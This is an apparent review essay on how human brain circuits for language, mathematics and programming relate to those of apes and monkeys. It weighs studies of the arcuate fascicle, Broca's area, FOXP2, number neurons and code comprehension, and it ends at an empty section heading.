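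The human lower frontal cortex differed clearly from the macaque's but had no clear hotspot of difference from the chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees had some arcuate connections there, though fewer than humans, and macaques had none. Bryant and colleagues infer that the tract extended first in the frontal lobe, in the ape line, and only later in the temporal lobe, in the human line. This order is the simplest reading of three living species, but it could change as researchers add others. Bryant and colleagues also argue that researchers have focused too much on prefrontal cortex in their theories of human uniqueness.

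### Is the arcuate fascicle's longer reach new?

The arcuate fascicle links the main language areas in humans, so its branch to the middle temporal gyrus has been important in theories of how language evolved. Until recently, most researchers thought only humans had this branch.

Becker, Eichner and colleagues (2025), in *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees*, looked for the branch again in the brains of 20 chimpanzees that had died in the wild, in sanctuaries or in zoos. Each scan took about 90 hours and had a resolution of half a millimetre. The researchers traced the branch in eight of the animals using a strict method that follows only the most likely direction at each step. They then found it in all 20 using a probabilistic method, which tries many plausible paths and counts how many reach the target.

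In chimpanzees, the link between the arcuate fasciculus and the middle temporal gyrus was weak. On the left side of the brain, the arcuate's link to the superior temporal gyrus, the next ridge up, was 14.3 times as strong. In humans, the middle temporal link was 6.32 times as strong as the superior one. The relative strength of the two links therefore differed about 90-fold between the species. That number is rough because it counts computed paths rather than actual fibres, and because the human scans were coarser and came from living people. But the reversal is much too large to dismiss on those grounds.

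Bryant and colleagues had found no such link in chimpanzees, even at the points that best matched the human middle temporal gyrus. The most likely reason is the low resolution of their chimpanzee scans, which used cubes 1.8 millimetres on a side, with about 46 times the volume of Becker's. The branch runs beside a large visual tract, and in a cube that size the tract's signal can hide the signal from a few fibres. A weak link would also make up only a small share of a point's profile.

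Becker and colleagues are therefore more convincing on whether the branch exists, since coarse scans could easily miss it. Some doubt remains, because probabilistic tracking can produce false paths and the strict method did not find the branch in 12 animals. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) again found the middle temporal extension only in humans, but it used previously established tracking protocols for the chimpanzees. Both sides agree that the link is far stronger in humans. They disagree about whether evolution strengthened a faint connection or created one by extending an old tract.

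In monkeys, researchers can check the scans against real fibres. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent and Divergent Connectivity Patterns of the Arcuate Fasciculus*, injected viruses into the lower frontal cortex of four macaques to make neurons there glow, then sliced the brains and photographed them in microscopic detail. They reconstructed 24 neurons from two of the macaques. Some followed the arcuate's curved route and ended in or near the auditory cortex, at the back of the upper temporal lobe. Scans likewise showed that the macaque tract mostly stops short of the middle temporal region it reaches in humans.

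Comparing the traced neurons with the scans also shows that diffusion MRI is less reliable at the frontal end of the tract. Huang and colleagues scored the overlap between the two on a scale where 1 means that one path lies entirely within the other. The score averaged 0.55 in the middle of the tract and 0.58 at the temporal end, but only 0.14 at the frontal end. They attribute the low score to the fibres spreading out in the frontal lobe.

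Among the areas that the arcuate reaches, Huang and colleagues found that frontal areas differ more between macaques and humans than temporal areas do, with average divergences of 1.89 and 1.35. This may not contradict Bryant and colleagues' emphasis on the temporal lobe. Huang's study compared only humans and macaques, so its results would include the frontal change that, on Bryant's account, happened before humans and chimpanzees split. The scans are also least reliable for the frontal areas.

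The arcuate's general route is older than the split between macaques and humans. Wang and colleagues used existing tracer data to find connections in marmosets between a frontal area and the auditory region, along a similar path. The marmoset line split from ours roughly 35 million years ago, so some version of the tract is probably at least that old.

Wang and colleagues also found that the tract's frontal end is more like a human's in marmosets than in macaques. They suggest that humans and marmosets, which are both highly vocal, evolved this feature independently. But the common ancestor may already have had it, and the macaque line may have lost some of it. This explanation seems at least as good, because marmosets and chimpanzees did not differ significantly in the strength of the connection.

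### Did growth create a new kind of cortex?

The evidence so far suggests that evolution kept the ape brain's basic plan but enlarged it and adjusted its connections. The strongest argument that growth itself produced a new kind of organization is the tethering hypothesis, which Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen proposed in *The evolution of distributed association networks in the human brain* (2013).

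As the cortex develops, chemical signals vary in strength across it, and early activity from the senses arrives at particular places. The hypothesis is that together these act as anchors for the sensory areas, which form hierarchies in which each stage passes its results to the next. In a small mammal, little of the cortex is far from an anchor. When the cortex expanded rapidly in our ancestors, large regions ended up far from any anchor. Buckner and Krienen suggest that these regions escaped the constraints that produce hierarchies and instead connected to one another, forming networks that stretch across the cortex and mature late. On this view, some of the circuits most important to human thought are a by-product of the cortex getting bigger.

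This would explain why association cortex takes up so much of the human brain and why its distant parts are so closely connected. It also requires few special genetic changes, which fits Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain follows the primate scaling rules. If this explanation is right, Soares's observer could understand every sensory hierarchy in a small-brained ancestor and still have little idea how the cortex between them would work once it had grown.

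Timing is one difficulty with using untethering to explain the change from ape to human. Bryant and colleagues note that macaques have a counterpart of the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that are active during many kinds of difficult tasks, although its connections are more extensive in humans. If association networks did come from untethering, much of it must have happened before the human line existed. Human brains would then have extended a kind of organization that an observer could already have seen in apes.

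Expansion also only partly matches rewiring. Mars and colleagues compared a map of wiring differences between humans and macaques with a map of how much each region had expanded, and the two overlapped but were not the same. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work concluding that expansion alone could not explain the arcuate's strong connection with the middle temporal gyrus. So even if the tethering hypothesis explains the general character of association cortex, something else has to explain why particular tracts became stronger.

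In 2021, Mikihito Shibata and colleagues reported that retinoic acid, a signalling molecule, is concentrated towards the front of the fetal cortex and helps to pattern the prefrontal region, which is part of association cortex. Mice that lacked two of its receptors developed weaker connections between prefrontal cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. These findings count against the idea that prefrontal cortex grew beyond the range of such signals, though the signals may still control it less tightly than they control the sensory areas.

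A more direct test would enlarge a developing cortex, change as little else as possible, and examine how the extra tissue connects. Heide and colleagues came close with the ARHGAP11B marmosets, but they studied the animals only as fetuses, before late-maturing networks could have formed.

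## Did language take over older circuits or get its own?

Most adults process language in a small set of frontal and temporal brain areas, mainly on the left, that do little else. This specialization doesn't show how the areas evolved, because they could still descend from circuits that controlled calls or hand movements in an ape. The evidence for older origins comes from studies of other animals, patients, genetics and a few experiments with tools, and some of it is weaker than its reputation suggests.

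### Broca's area in monkeys and apes

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who for years had said little except "tan". He found damage low in the left frontal lobe, in what anatomists now call Broca's area. This region consists of two cortical areas, numbered 44 and 45, and macaques and chimpanzees have homologues of both.

In macaques, these areas take part in calling. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* (Zhang, Song and Tan, 2026) reviews recordings from single neurons. In one set of 545 neurons from the lower outer part of the frontal lobe, about a third were active in connection with calls. Neurons in areas 44 and 45 were more active before a call, while those in the neighbouring premotor cortex were more associated with producing it. Steffen Hage and Andreas Nieder reported in 2013 that some neurons in the region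 fired before calls that monkeys had learned to make on cue, but not before spontaneous ones.

Damage to this region has little effect on how monkeys call, even though it resembles a primitive speech area. Humans can lose fluent speech after a stroke there, and Zhang and colleagues infer from this contrast that the area's function has changed. But the contrast may be smaller than it looks. They also describe a study of 134 stroke survivors in which damage to area 44 no longer predicted speech problems once the researchers accounted for damage to the front of the arcuate fascicle, the fibre bundle that links the main language areas.

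There is less evidence from apes. In 2008 Jared Taglialatela and colleagues scanned three chimpanzees that had just been gesturing and calling to ask a person for food, and found activity in their homologue of Broca's area. So the area may have had a role in communication before language existed, although three animals are too few to show this conclusively.

Zhang and colleagues argue that area 44 shifted from motor control to syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences. In humans, the upper part of the area mainly handles movement, and the lower front part specializes in syntax. When researchers aligned maps of human and chimpanzee brains, the chimpanzee's area 44 overlapped more with the movement region and less with the syntax region. The area has also grown, and by one estimate the left area 44 is 6.6 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while the whole brain is about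 three times as large. The ratio for area 44 was only 1.42 in a comparison that first mapped both species onto a standard cortical surface.

However, no chimpanzee in this work did anything with syntax. The "syntax region" of its brain is just the part in the position where humans process syntax. In macaques, area 44 is already divided into a back part that receives signals related to movement and a front part that receives signals from non-motor areas. The anatomy therefore fits a shift from motor control to syntax, but it also fits a history in which the human syntax region descends from tissue that never controlled movement and that evolution enlarged.

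### Grammar, memory and a pair of pliers

The neuroscientist Michael Ullman proposes that language arose from two memory systems that other mammals also have. In his account, vocabulary depends on declarative memory, which stores facts and events and relies on the hippocampus. Grammar depends on procedural memory, which gradually learns skills and habits and relies on frontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select and order actions.

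In 1997 Ullman and colleagues tested people on the past tenses of English verbs. Patients with Alzheimer's disease, which damages declarative memory early, had particular trouble with irregular forms such as "dug", which a speaker has to memorize. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the basal ganglia, had more trouble adding "-ed" by rule. *Idea Density and Grammatical Complexity as Neurocognitive Markers* (Iacono and Feltis, 2025) reports a similar split between dementias. Early Alzheimer's reduces the number of ideas people pack into their sentences but largely spares grammar, while some forms of frontotemporal dementia damage grammar early.

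The division is less clear-cut than the original theory suggests. In 2018, Phillip Hamrick, Jarrad Lum and Ullman pooled studies of language learners and found that vocabulary was linked only to declarative memory, but grammar was linked to both systems.

A better-known experiment connects grammar with tools. In *Tool use and syntactic skills improve each other via shared neural patterns*, Brozzoli, Thibault and colleagues scanned 20 people as they moved objects with a tool or a bare hand, and as they read two kinds of French sentences. (*Science* published the study in 2021, with Simon Thibault as first author.) Inserm's *Using Mechanical Tools Improves Our Language Skills* (2021) gives English examples. "The scientist who admires the poet writes an article" is easier to understand than "The scientist whom the poet admires writes an article," because in the second sentence the reader has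 to work out that the scientist is the one being admired.

Planning to use the tool and reading the hard sentences activated overlapping parts of the basal ganglia, in the left caudate and in the pallidum on both sides, with similar patterns of activity. There was no overlap in activation between planning a bare-hand movement and reading the sentences, or between a working-memory task and planning to use the tool.

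The team then tested whether training one skill improves the other:

- 78 people practised putting pegs into holes, either with 30-centimetre pliers or by hand. Only those who used the pliers got better at the hard sentences.
- 39 people took part in a follow-up with a third group, whose hand training imitated the constraints of the tool. Again, only the pliers helped.
- 48 people practised sentences instead. Training on the hard ones improved their use of the tool, but training on easy ones did not.

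The transfer in both directions is the most interesting result, because overlap in a scan could come from separate but neighbouring neurons. But the 39 people were split into three groups, so each group had only about 13. *Reaching for a domain-general syntax* reports a later experiment with 40 people, in which the similarity to hard sentences appeared only while people reached for an object with the pliers, not while they were holding it. This fits the team's theory that the brain has to insert the tool into its plan for the movement, much as a reader inserts one clause into another.

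Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) offer a more mundane explanation in *The Extended Language Network*. The basal ganglia respond strongly to difficult tasks in general, so they would respond more to the hard sentences even if they didn't process language itself. When the researchers scanned people who were simply reading or listening, no part of the basal ganglia responded reliably to language. The left caudate and putamen responded slightly during reading but not during listening, whereas regions that process language itself should respond during both.

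Thibault's working-memory control answers part of this objection, but it doesn't rule out every kind of difficulty. Wolna's test compares ordinary language with nonwords or garbled speech, so it could miss a contribution from the basal ganglia that occurs only when a sentence is hard to parse. Such a contribution would help with grammar, but it would be a much smaller role than Ullman claims.

Evidence from brain damage is harder to explain as a side effect of effort in the scanner. *Causal evidence for a shared mechanism linking language and tool use* (Fan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 100 adults with brain injuries, who matched sentences to pictures and demonstrated how to use household tools. Their scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.53, and at 0.32 after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of single words and the ability to imitate movements. Damage in 11 regions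 of the left hemisphere was associated with worse performance on both tasks. After further controls, including one for working memory, the pattern of damage that impaired language closely matched the pattern that impaired tool use only in the putamen and a strip of motor cortex.

This is good evidence that both abilities need something in or near the putamen. Thibault's scans, however, implicated the caudate and pallidum. An injury of a few cubic centimetres can also destroy two separate circuits at once, or cut fibres passing through to other regions.

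Fan and colleagues also compared 40 deaf people who had learned sign language from birth or from about the age of seven. Those who had signed from birth were better at demonstrating how to use tools. If early language improves tool use, then some of the connection between language and tool use develops during childhood, and researchers can't treat that part as a record of evolution.

### An old gene in a new role

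About half the members of one London family, over three generations, have great difficulty coordinating the mouth movements of speech, and many also struggle with grammar. In 2001 Cecilia Lai and colleagues traced the disorder to a change in one DNA letter of a gene called FOXP2.

The gene FOXP2 is far older than language. The human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee's at two of its 715 amino acids and from the mouse's at three. Songbirds also have the gene. In 2007 Sebastian Haesler and colleagues reduced its activity in a song region of the basal ganglia in young zebra finches, and the birds copied their tutors' songs inaccurately. Two years later, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues gave mice the two human changes. Neurons in the mice's basal ganglia grew longer branches and adjusted some of their connections more readily.

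*Built to Adapt* (Hauptman, Liu and Bedny, 2024) repeats a 2002 claim that natural selection recently acted on the gene FOXP2. But in 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues searched a larger and more diverse set of human genomes and found no sign of recent selection. Neanderthals also had both of the human changes to the gene, so these changes cannot explain what separates us from them.

FOXP2 affects how active many other genes are, in the lungs as well as the brain. So evolution reused the gene, but that doesn't show whether language reused an old circuit, because a gene can be active in an old circuit, a new one, or both. FOXP2 is relevant here mainly because of its role in the basal ganglia, where it affects learned sounds in both birds and people.

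### Scanning one brain at a time

The strongest evidence for dedicated circuits comes from the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues at MIT, who locate the language areas separately in each person. Someone lies in the scanner and reads sentences, then strings of pronounceable nonwords. Both involve looking at letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. Within each of several broad search zones, the researchers pick out the small cubes of brain whose activity differs most between the two. They then measure those cubes again in separate data, so that a chance fluctuation in the first scan can't produce the result, and see how the same cubes respond to other tasks. (Researchers have since borrowed the method to look for language-selective units in AI language models.)

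Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011), in *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, used this approach to test arithmetic, working memory, cognitive control and music, all of which earlier studies had reported as sharing areas with language. They produced little or no response in the language areas located in each person. Hauptman and colleagues describe similar results for formal logic and computer code, which mainly engage a different network, in the frontal and parietal lobes.

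The earlier studies had mostly averaged scans across people, which can make two neighbouring areas look like one shared area. Suppose that at one spot in the frontal lobe, half of people have language tissue, which responds to sentences with a strength of 2 and to a memory task with a strength of 0. The other half have tissue for difficult tasks, which responds to sentences with 0 and to the memory task with 2. The average response is 1 for both tasks, so the spot seems to serve both, although in each person it serves only one.

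Wolna and colleagues scanned 772 people and found that the areas most responsive to language vary in location from person to person. Among the 706 native English speakers, no spot was in the most language-responsive fifth of the brain for more than about 78% of people. When the researchers averaged over whole regions of a standard brain atlas, 11 regions appeared to respond more to language than to a demanding memory task. When they instead located the language tissue in each person within those regions, the number rose to 20, and the difference in response was two to three times as large. Averaging had made some frontal regions appear to serve both language and memory, even though the two hardly overlapped within any individual.

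Anderson's pooled scans are vulnerable to this objection, since even his smallest patches of cortex were large enough to contain a language area in one person and its neighbour in another. Hauptman and colleagues reject his picture of the mature brain for a similar reason. They think individual brains contain highly specialized tissue, and that cortex is flexible in the sense that a given piece could have specialized in something else. This seems right for the main language areas, but it doesn't explain the evidence from brain damage or training, which doesn't depend on averaging scans.

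The MIT group made its fullest case for a distinct language network in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024). The paper describes a set of areas that respond to language whether people hear, read or produce it, and that people need to use language. "Natural kind" means that the network is a real unit of the brain, not just a convenient label. Other groups using different methods have found something similar. *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* reports that the language network did not respond to increases in working memory load. According to *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, six different reading tasks identified the same language tissue in each of 52 people.

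Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) disputed the boundary in a letter replying to the review, arguing that language is spread much more widely through the brain. Wolna and colleagues found language-selective tissue well outside the classic areas, including in the cerebellum and the hippocampus, but the language tissue they found in the cortex and cerebellum made up only about 3.5% of the brain's grey matter.

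They specify that "selective" means selective compared with one task, remembering positions on a grid. This matters for Ullman's theory because the hippocampal tissue that didn't respond to the grid task might still respond when someone recalls a fact or an event, which the experiment didn't test. The scanner's resolution is also limited, so a cube of tissue that responds only to language could still contain a few neurons that do other things.

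### Selective now, shared before

How a brain area behaves in adults doesn't reveal its origins. The clearest example is the patch of cortex that responds to written words. Before a child learns to read, this tissue helps to recognize objects. A scan of an adult reader would show a specialized area but not its earlier use.

The same could be true of language over evolutionary time. *The core language network separated from other networks during primate evolution*, a response to the 2024 review, combines the two positions in its title. On this view, living people have a distinct language network that shares an evolutionary origin with other networks.

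Vocal learning, the ability to make new sounds by imitation, is the best test case. Humans, songbirds, parrots and hummingbirds have this ability, while other primates have very little of it. In 2008 Gesa Feenders, Erich Jarvis and colleagues mapped which brain areas became active when birds moved without singing. In all three groups of vocal-learning birds, the movement areas lay right beside the song areas. Ring doves, which don't learn their calls, had similar movement areas but no song areas next to them. Evidence like this underlies Chakraborty and Jarvis's hypothesis that the song circuits began as a copy of the movement circuits.

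A songbird with damage to one of its main song areas may lose its song but can still hop and feed. The song circuit is therefore selective by the standards researchers apply to the human language network. If the copying hypothesis is right, it is also a modified copy of a movement circuit. So evidence that a circuit is dedicated to one function can't refute the claim that it came from an older circuit.

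The copying is still an inference, because the song areas could also have formed when part of an existing movement circuit specialized and split off. There may be a parallel in humans, who have two areas of motor cortex on each side of the brain that control the larynx, while monkeys seem to have one. In 2017, Michel Belyk and Steven Brown discussed whether one of the human areas is a duplicate.

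Even if it is, that would explain how humans gained control of their voices, not how they gained language. Deaf people who sign use largely the same frontal and temporal language areas as people who speak, as Hauptman and colleagues point out, so what those areas do isn't specific to the voice.

### Language in unusual places

Many babies who lose the brain tissue that usually handles language still learn to talk normally, so evolution did not build a language circuit that can work only there. In 2022 Elissa Newport and colleagues studied teenagers and young adults who had suffered a stroke around birth in the left-hemisphere areas that usually process sentences. The participants understood sentences as well as their healthy siblings did. In almost all of them, the matching areas of the right hemisphere had taken over. They did worse on some abilities unrelated to language, which the reorganization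 may have weakened.

Adult brains are much less flexible. After a stroke in the left frontal lobe, adults can recover some speech as surviving tissue nearby and areas in the right hemisphere become more active, but many never recover fully.

The new location isn't arbitrary even in babies. In 2022 Greta Tuckute, Fedorenko and colleagues described a woman who had grown up without a left temporal lobe. Her language areas were on the right. Her left frontal lobe was intact and responded normally to other demanding tasks, but contained no language areas. This is a single case, but it suggests that Broca's area doesn't become a language area by itself and may need a working counterpart in the temporal lobe.

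A more extreme example comes from people blind from birth. Parts of their visual cortex respond to spoken sentences, and the response depends on both grammar and meaning. Hauptman and colleagues review evidence that this activity helps blind people process language. Magnetic pulses to the visual cortex cause them to make mistakes when they read braille or come up with a verb. The effect is strongest in people who have never seen, so it depends on a period early in life. One report also described language responses in the primary visual cortex of sighted people, but Wolna and colleagues could not reproduce the finding.

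Visual cortex was processing sight long before primates evolved. If it can help with grammar, an area's evolutionary history limits what it can do much less than one might expect. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that the workings of cortex are not fixed. Anderson could reply that vision and grammar use the same very abstract operation, but nobody has said what that operation is, which makes this reply hard to test.

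A brain area's connections seem to predict what it does better than its location. The visual cortex has links with language areas in sighted people, and in blind people the parts of it that respond most to language are the ones most closely coupled to the language network. The woman without a left temporal lobe fits this pattern, since her left frontal lobe lacked its usual connections to that lobe. A map of which area does what would therefore work for Soares's observer in most brains, because most brains develop in similar conditions. To predict the exceptions, the observer would have to know the wiring and how the animal grew up.

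### How to tell reuse from duplication

It is well established that the main language areas respond selectively to language, at the resolution of a brain scanner, and that a young brain can build them elsewhere. The claims that area 44 changed function from action to syntax and that evolution duplicated a vocal pathway in humans both rest on the position and connections of the structures involved.

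To do better, researchers would have to compare cells. They could scan people who have agreed to donate their brains, and map each person's language areas and the neighbouring areas that respond to action or difficult tasks. After the donors die, researchers could measure which genes are active in each type of cell in those areas, and do the same in the matching parts of chimpanzee and macaque brains. If evolution copied a circuit, the human language area and one of its neighbours should both resemble the same area in the chimpanzee.

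If language reuses a circuit, there should be only one human match, and the same neurons should serve both language and the older task. Researchers could check this directly in people with epilepsy, some of whom have electrodes surgically placed in their brains, and could also test whether stimulating the spot disrupts both abilities. If there is one match but its neurons serve only language, language took over the circuit and the old function moved or disappeared.

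A circuit that split in two would be easy to mistake for one that evolution copied, but only splitting removes part of the original. Researchers could look for a missing part by comparing the movement areas of songbirds with those of close relatives that don't learn their songs, and then look for a similar gap beside the human language areas.

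## Do mathematics, programming and other abstract thought run on older circuits?

People have done complex mathematics for about 5,000 years and written computer programs for less than a century, so evolution has had no time to build a circuit for either. Both skills make little use of the language areas. They mainly engage frontal and parietal areas that have counterparts in monkeys and also respond to many other difficult tasks. It is less clear whether those areas do the same thing when someone proves a theorem as they did before mathematics existed.

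### Neurons tuned to number

Monkeys, babies and adults who never learned to count can all judge roughly how many objects they see. In monkeys, researchers have found neurons that could support this ability. A neuron's tuning curve is a graph of how fast it fires for each number of dots on a screen. A neuron tuned to three might fire 20 times a second for three dots, 14 times for two or four, and nine times for one or five. A rate of 14 could therefore mean two dots or four. But a neuron tuned to four would fire fast for four dots and slowly for two, so the two neurons' rates together distinguish these cases.

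Most early recordings came from monkeys that had practised number tasks, so the practice might have created the neurons' tuning to number. In *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"*, Viswanathan and Nieder (2013) avoided this problem by training two monkeys to match sets of dots by colour. The number of dots varied from one to five but did not affect the reward. The researchers also varied the dots' size and position, and used control displays with equal total area and density. Both monkeys matched colours almost perfectly but performed at chance when tested on number.

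In monkeys that had not been trained on number, 13% of the 238 neurons recorded in one parietal area were selective for number, as were 14% of 268 neurons in prefrontal cortex. The parietal area lies at the bottom of the intraparietal sulcus, a long groove in the parietal lobe. Its neurons typically signalled number after 71 milliseconds, compared with 124 for the prefrontal ones, so the parietal area probably extracts number and passes it to prefrontal cortex. Training seems to raise the prefrontal share, since about 30% of neurons there were selective in earlier studies of monkeys trained on number. The parietal share was about the same with or without training.

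Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found parietal neurons that had no preferred number and whose activity changed steadily as the number of dots went from 2 to 32. These neurons may supply the running total that other neurons use to respond to particular numbers.

Finding neurons tuned to number in both monkeys and people doesn't show that both inherited the same circuit, because such tuning may arise easily. Crows and newborn chicks have number-selective neurons too, according to *Numerosity as a visual property*, which suggests that perceiving number may be inborn in vertebrates. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found number-tuned units even in an untrained artificial vision network.

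Direct evidence from people comes from a different part of the brain, the medial temporal lobe, which lies deep on the inner side. In 2018 Esther Kutter and colleagues recorded from 585 neurons there in nine patients with epilepsy, who did simple sums with numbers presented as dots or as numerals. About 16% of the neurons were tuned to the number of dots, and a separate group of about 3% was tuned to numerals. Because of where the electrodes were, the recordings can't show what happens in the human intraparietal sulcus.

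### Do these areas specialize in number?

A neuron can carry information about number even if the animal doesn't need that neuron to judge number. In *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017) used a drug to silence either of two areas in the intraparietal sulcus of two monkeys. The monkeys had to choose the set with more red dots in a number task, and the set with the deeper red in a colour task. Silencing either area made them worse at both tasks by similar amounts.

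This suggests that the areas do something more general than represent number, such as directing attention or comparing any two quantities. The test didn't perfectly isolate number comparison, because the monkeys had to tell red dots from blue or green ones before comparing how many there were. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* also cites an earlier experiment by Sawamura and colleagues as evidence that number neurons matter for behaviour. When they silenced a different parietal area, monkeys could no longer make the correct number of movements, although they could still move and choose between actions normally.

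In people, injuries to the intraparietal sulcus can impair calculation while sparing other abilities, and magnetic pulses over the region disrupt arithmetic. But arithmetic has several components. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a study of 28 adults in which the angular gyrus, a neighbouring part of the parietal lobe, was most active when people remembered an answer, while a wider frontal and parietal network was active when they worked it out.

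### Topology and subtraction in the same places

Soares's observer couldn't follow topology. In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) tested people on topology and three other fields of mathematics while scanning their brains. They compared 15 professional mathematicians with 15 humanities specialists who had the same level of education but had taken no mathematics since high school.

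Each person listened to 72 mathematical statements, 18 each from topology, geometry, algebra and analysis (the theory behind calculus). Another 18 were about nature and history. In each category, a third of the statements were true, a third were false, and a third were grammatical but meaningless. After each one, people had four seconds to decide which it was. One mathematical statement was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant." One nonmathematical statement was about whether the ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who couldn't pay their debts.

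The mathematicians judged 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general-knowledge statements correctly, so the two kinds were about equally hard for them. The humanities specialists scored 64% on general knowledge but only 37% on mathematics, where guessing would have given 33%.

When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose on both sides of the brain, mainly in the intraparietal sulcus, the lower part of the temporal lobe and several parts of prefrontal cortex. All four fields of mathematics engaged these areas, and geometry produced slightly more activity in two of them. The humanities specialists did not show this response. The mathematics may have sounded like gibberish to them, since it activated some of the same areas as the nonsense statements about nature and history.

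These areas overlap with the multiple-demand network, so they might have been responding only to effort. Amalric and Dehaene checked this by comparing the mathematical statements each mathematician found easy with the general-knowledge statements the same person found hard. The easy mathematics still produced more activity in these areas.

The participants also did subtractions such as 7 − 2 and looked at numerals. The areas active in these simple tasks overlapped entirely with the ones the mathematicians used for advanced mathematics. The overlap hardly changed when the researchers left out statements that referred to number indirectly, for example by mentioning a unit sphere. The researchers also located the language areas in each person. These areas were active as people listened, but responded no more to mathematics than to general knowledge.

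Amalric and Dehaene also compared the patterns of activity within the shared areas. Suppose three neighbouring cubes of brain respond to one task with strengths of 5, 2 and 1. If they respond to another task with 10, 4 and 2, the response is twice as strong but the pattern is the same, so the correlation is 1. If they respond with 1, 2 and 5, the average strength is unchanged but the correlation is −0.85. In the parietal and temporal areas, the mathematicians' pattern for advanced mathematics was closer to their pattern for arithmetic than to the one for ordinary sentences.

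So topology apparently doesn't need its own area, and an observer who had mapped these areas in an ancestor would know roughly where to look. That is useful knowledge about parts, but Soares's claim is mainly about contents, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone could tell what the mathematicians were thinking. It pooled the 18 topology statements, and in the shared areas the patterns for the four fields resembled one another more than any of them resembled the pattern for general knowledge, so an observer could at best have learned from them that someone was doing mathematics.

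Scans of experts also can't show how the overlap came about. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari made this point in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* Learning arithmetic may lay the foundation for advanced mathematics, or becoming a mathematician may change how a person does arithmetic. He suggested scanning people as they learn.

*On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) reports that blind mathematicians use a network similar to that of sighted mathematicians, so the network can develop without sight, but their visual cortex was also active. *Algebra dissociates from arithmetic in the brain semantic network*, a study of 30 undergraduates, reports that algebra activated the angular gyrus more than arithmetic did, while arithmetic activated a different part of the left parietal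 lobe more. Different kinds of mathematics can therefore use somewhat different mixtures of areas.

### Which areas respond to code?

Programming suits the kind of study Ansari had in mind because many people first learn it as adults. Researchers began by identifying which brain areas experienced programmers use.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned 15 people with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The participants read short Python functions and judged what each would output. In the control task, they memorized functions with scrambled words and symbols. Real code produced more activity in a frontal and parietal network, mostly on the left. This activity overlapped most with activity for formal logic problems, somewhat less with that for algebra, and little with that for language.

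Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) used a stricter comparison in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*. Reading a program requires decoding the notation and working out what the program does, so participants solved some problems written as code and others that described the same kinds of operations in English. The difference in brain activity between the two isolates the reading of code. The researchers tested 24 people on Python and 19 on ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children.

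The multiple-demand network responded more strongly to code than to the English versions in both experiments, even though the English versions generally took people longer. The language network responded more to the English. It responded somewhat to Python, but no more strongly to ScratchJr than to meaningless words. English words in the Python code didn't explain the difference, because replacing variable names with Japanese ones had no effect, even in people who knew no Japanese.

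The two groups agree about the networks but describe the result differently. Liu and colleagues emphasize the resemblance to logic, while Ivanova and colleagues found no part of the multiple-demand network that specialized in code and see programming as one more use of a general-purpose system. Ivanova's group also found that reading the code itself involved both hemispheres, and that working out what the program does produced the left-sided activity. This would explain why Liu's comparison, which combined the two processes, mostly showed activity on the left.

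A review of earlier scans gives the language-related areas a larger role. Castelhano, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use*, pooled 73 studies of calculation, 68 of reading and seven of programming. Brain activity during programming looked more like activity during calculation, but it clearly overlapped with activity during reading. Pooling results across people can make neighbouring areas look like one, which weakens this overlap as evidence against a separation between programming and language.

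### Before and after a first programming course

Liu and colleagues also tested whether patterns of brain activity carried information about the code. Half of the functions contained a "for" loop, which repeats an instruction for every item in a list, and half contained an "if" conditional, which runs an instruction only if a condition holds. The researchers trained software to tell the two apart from brain activity, then tested it on patterns that weren't used in training. In the frontal, parietal and temporal areas that responded to code, it was right 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in difficulty could explain part of this accuracy, because people answered more slowly for the loops.

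These programmers had years of practice, so the patterns might have formed as they learned to program. *Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms* (Liu and Bedny, 2025) tested this by scanning 22 university students before and after their first Python course, which lasted one semester. The students read plain English descriptions of the algorithms before the course and Python code after it.

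The same frontal and parietal network was active before and after the course. Its patterns distinguished loops from conditionals even before the students had learned any code, and the patterns from the two times shared information about which algorithm the student was reading. An earlier version of the work by Bedny and Liu also reports that the patterns reflected the algorithms' abstract meaning, not superficial features of the text. Otherwise, the patterns might have differed only because English descriptions of loops and conditionals probably use different words.

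The experiment is probably the best evidence that a modern skill can take over existing patterns of brain activity as well as existing areas. This is encouraging for observers, because a decoder trained on a student's brain activity before the course might still pick up something about the algorithms afterwards. But people who have never programmed already understand the ideas behind loops and conditionals. A cook following a recipe may stir each pan in turn, or add water if the sauce is thick. The course gave students a new notation for these ideas, whereas someone learning topology has to learn new ideas as well as notation.

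The experiment also doesn't show that the patterns are old in evolutionary terms, because the students had spent about two decades learning from other people before their first scan. In *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program* (Rosen, 2025), Marina Bedny says of the capacity to code that "We might even be born with it." She may be right, but scans of university students can't show whether the capacity is inborn.

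### A map for concepts

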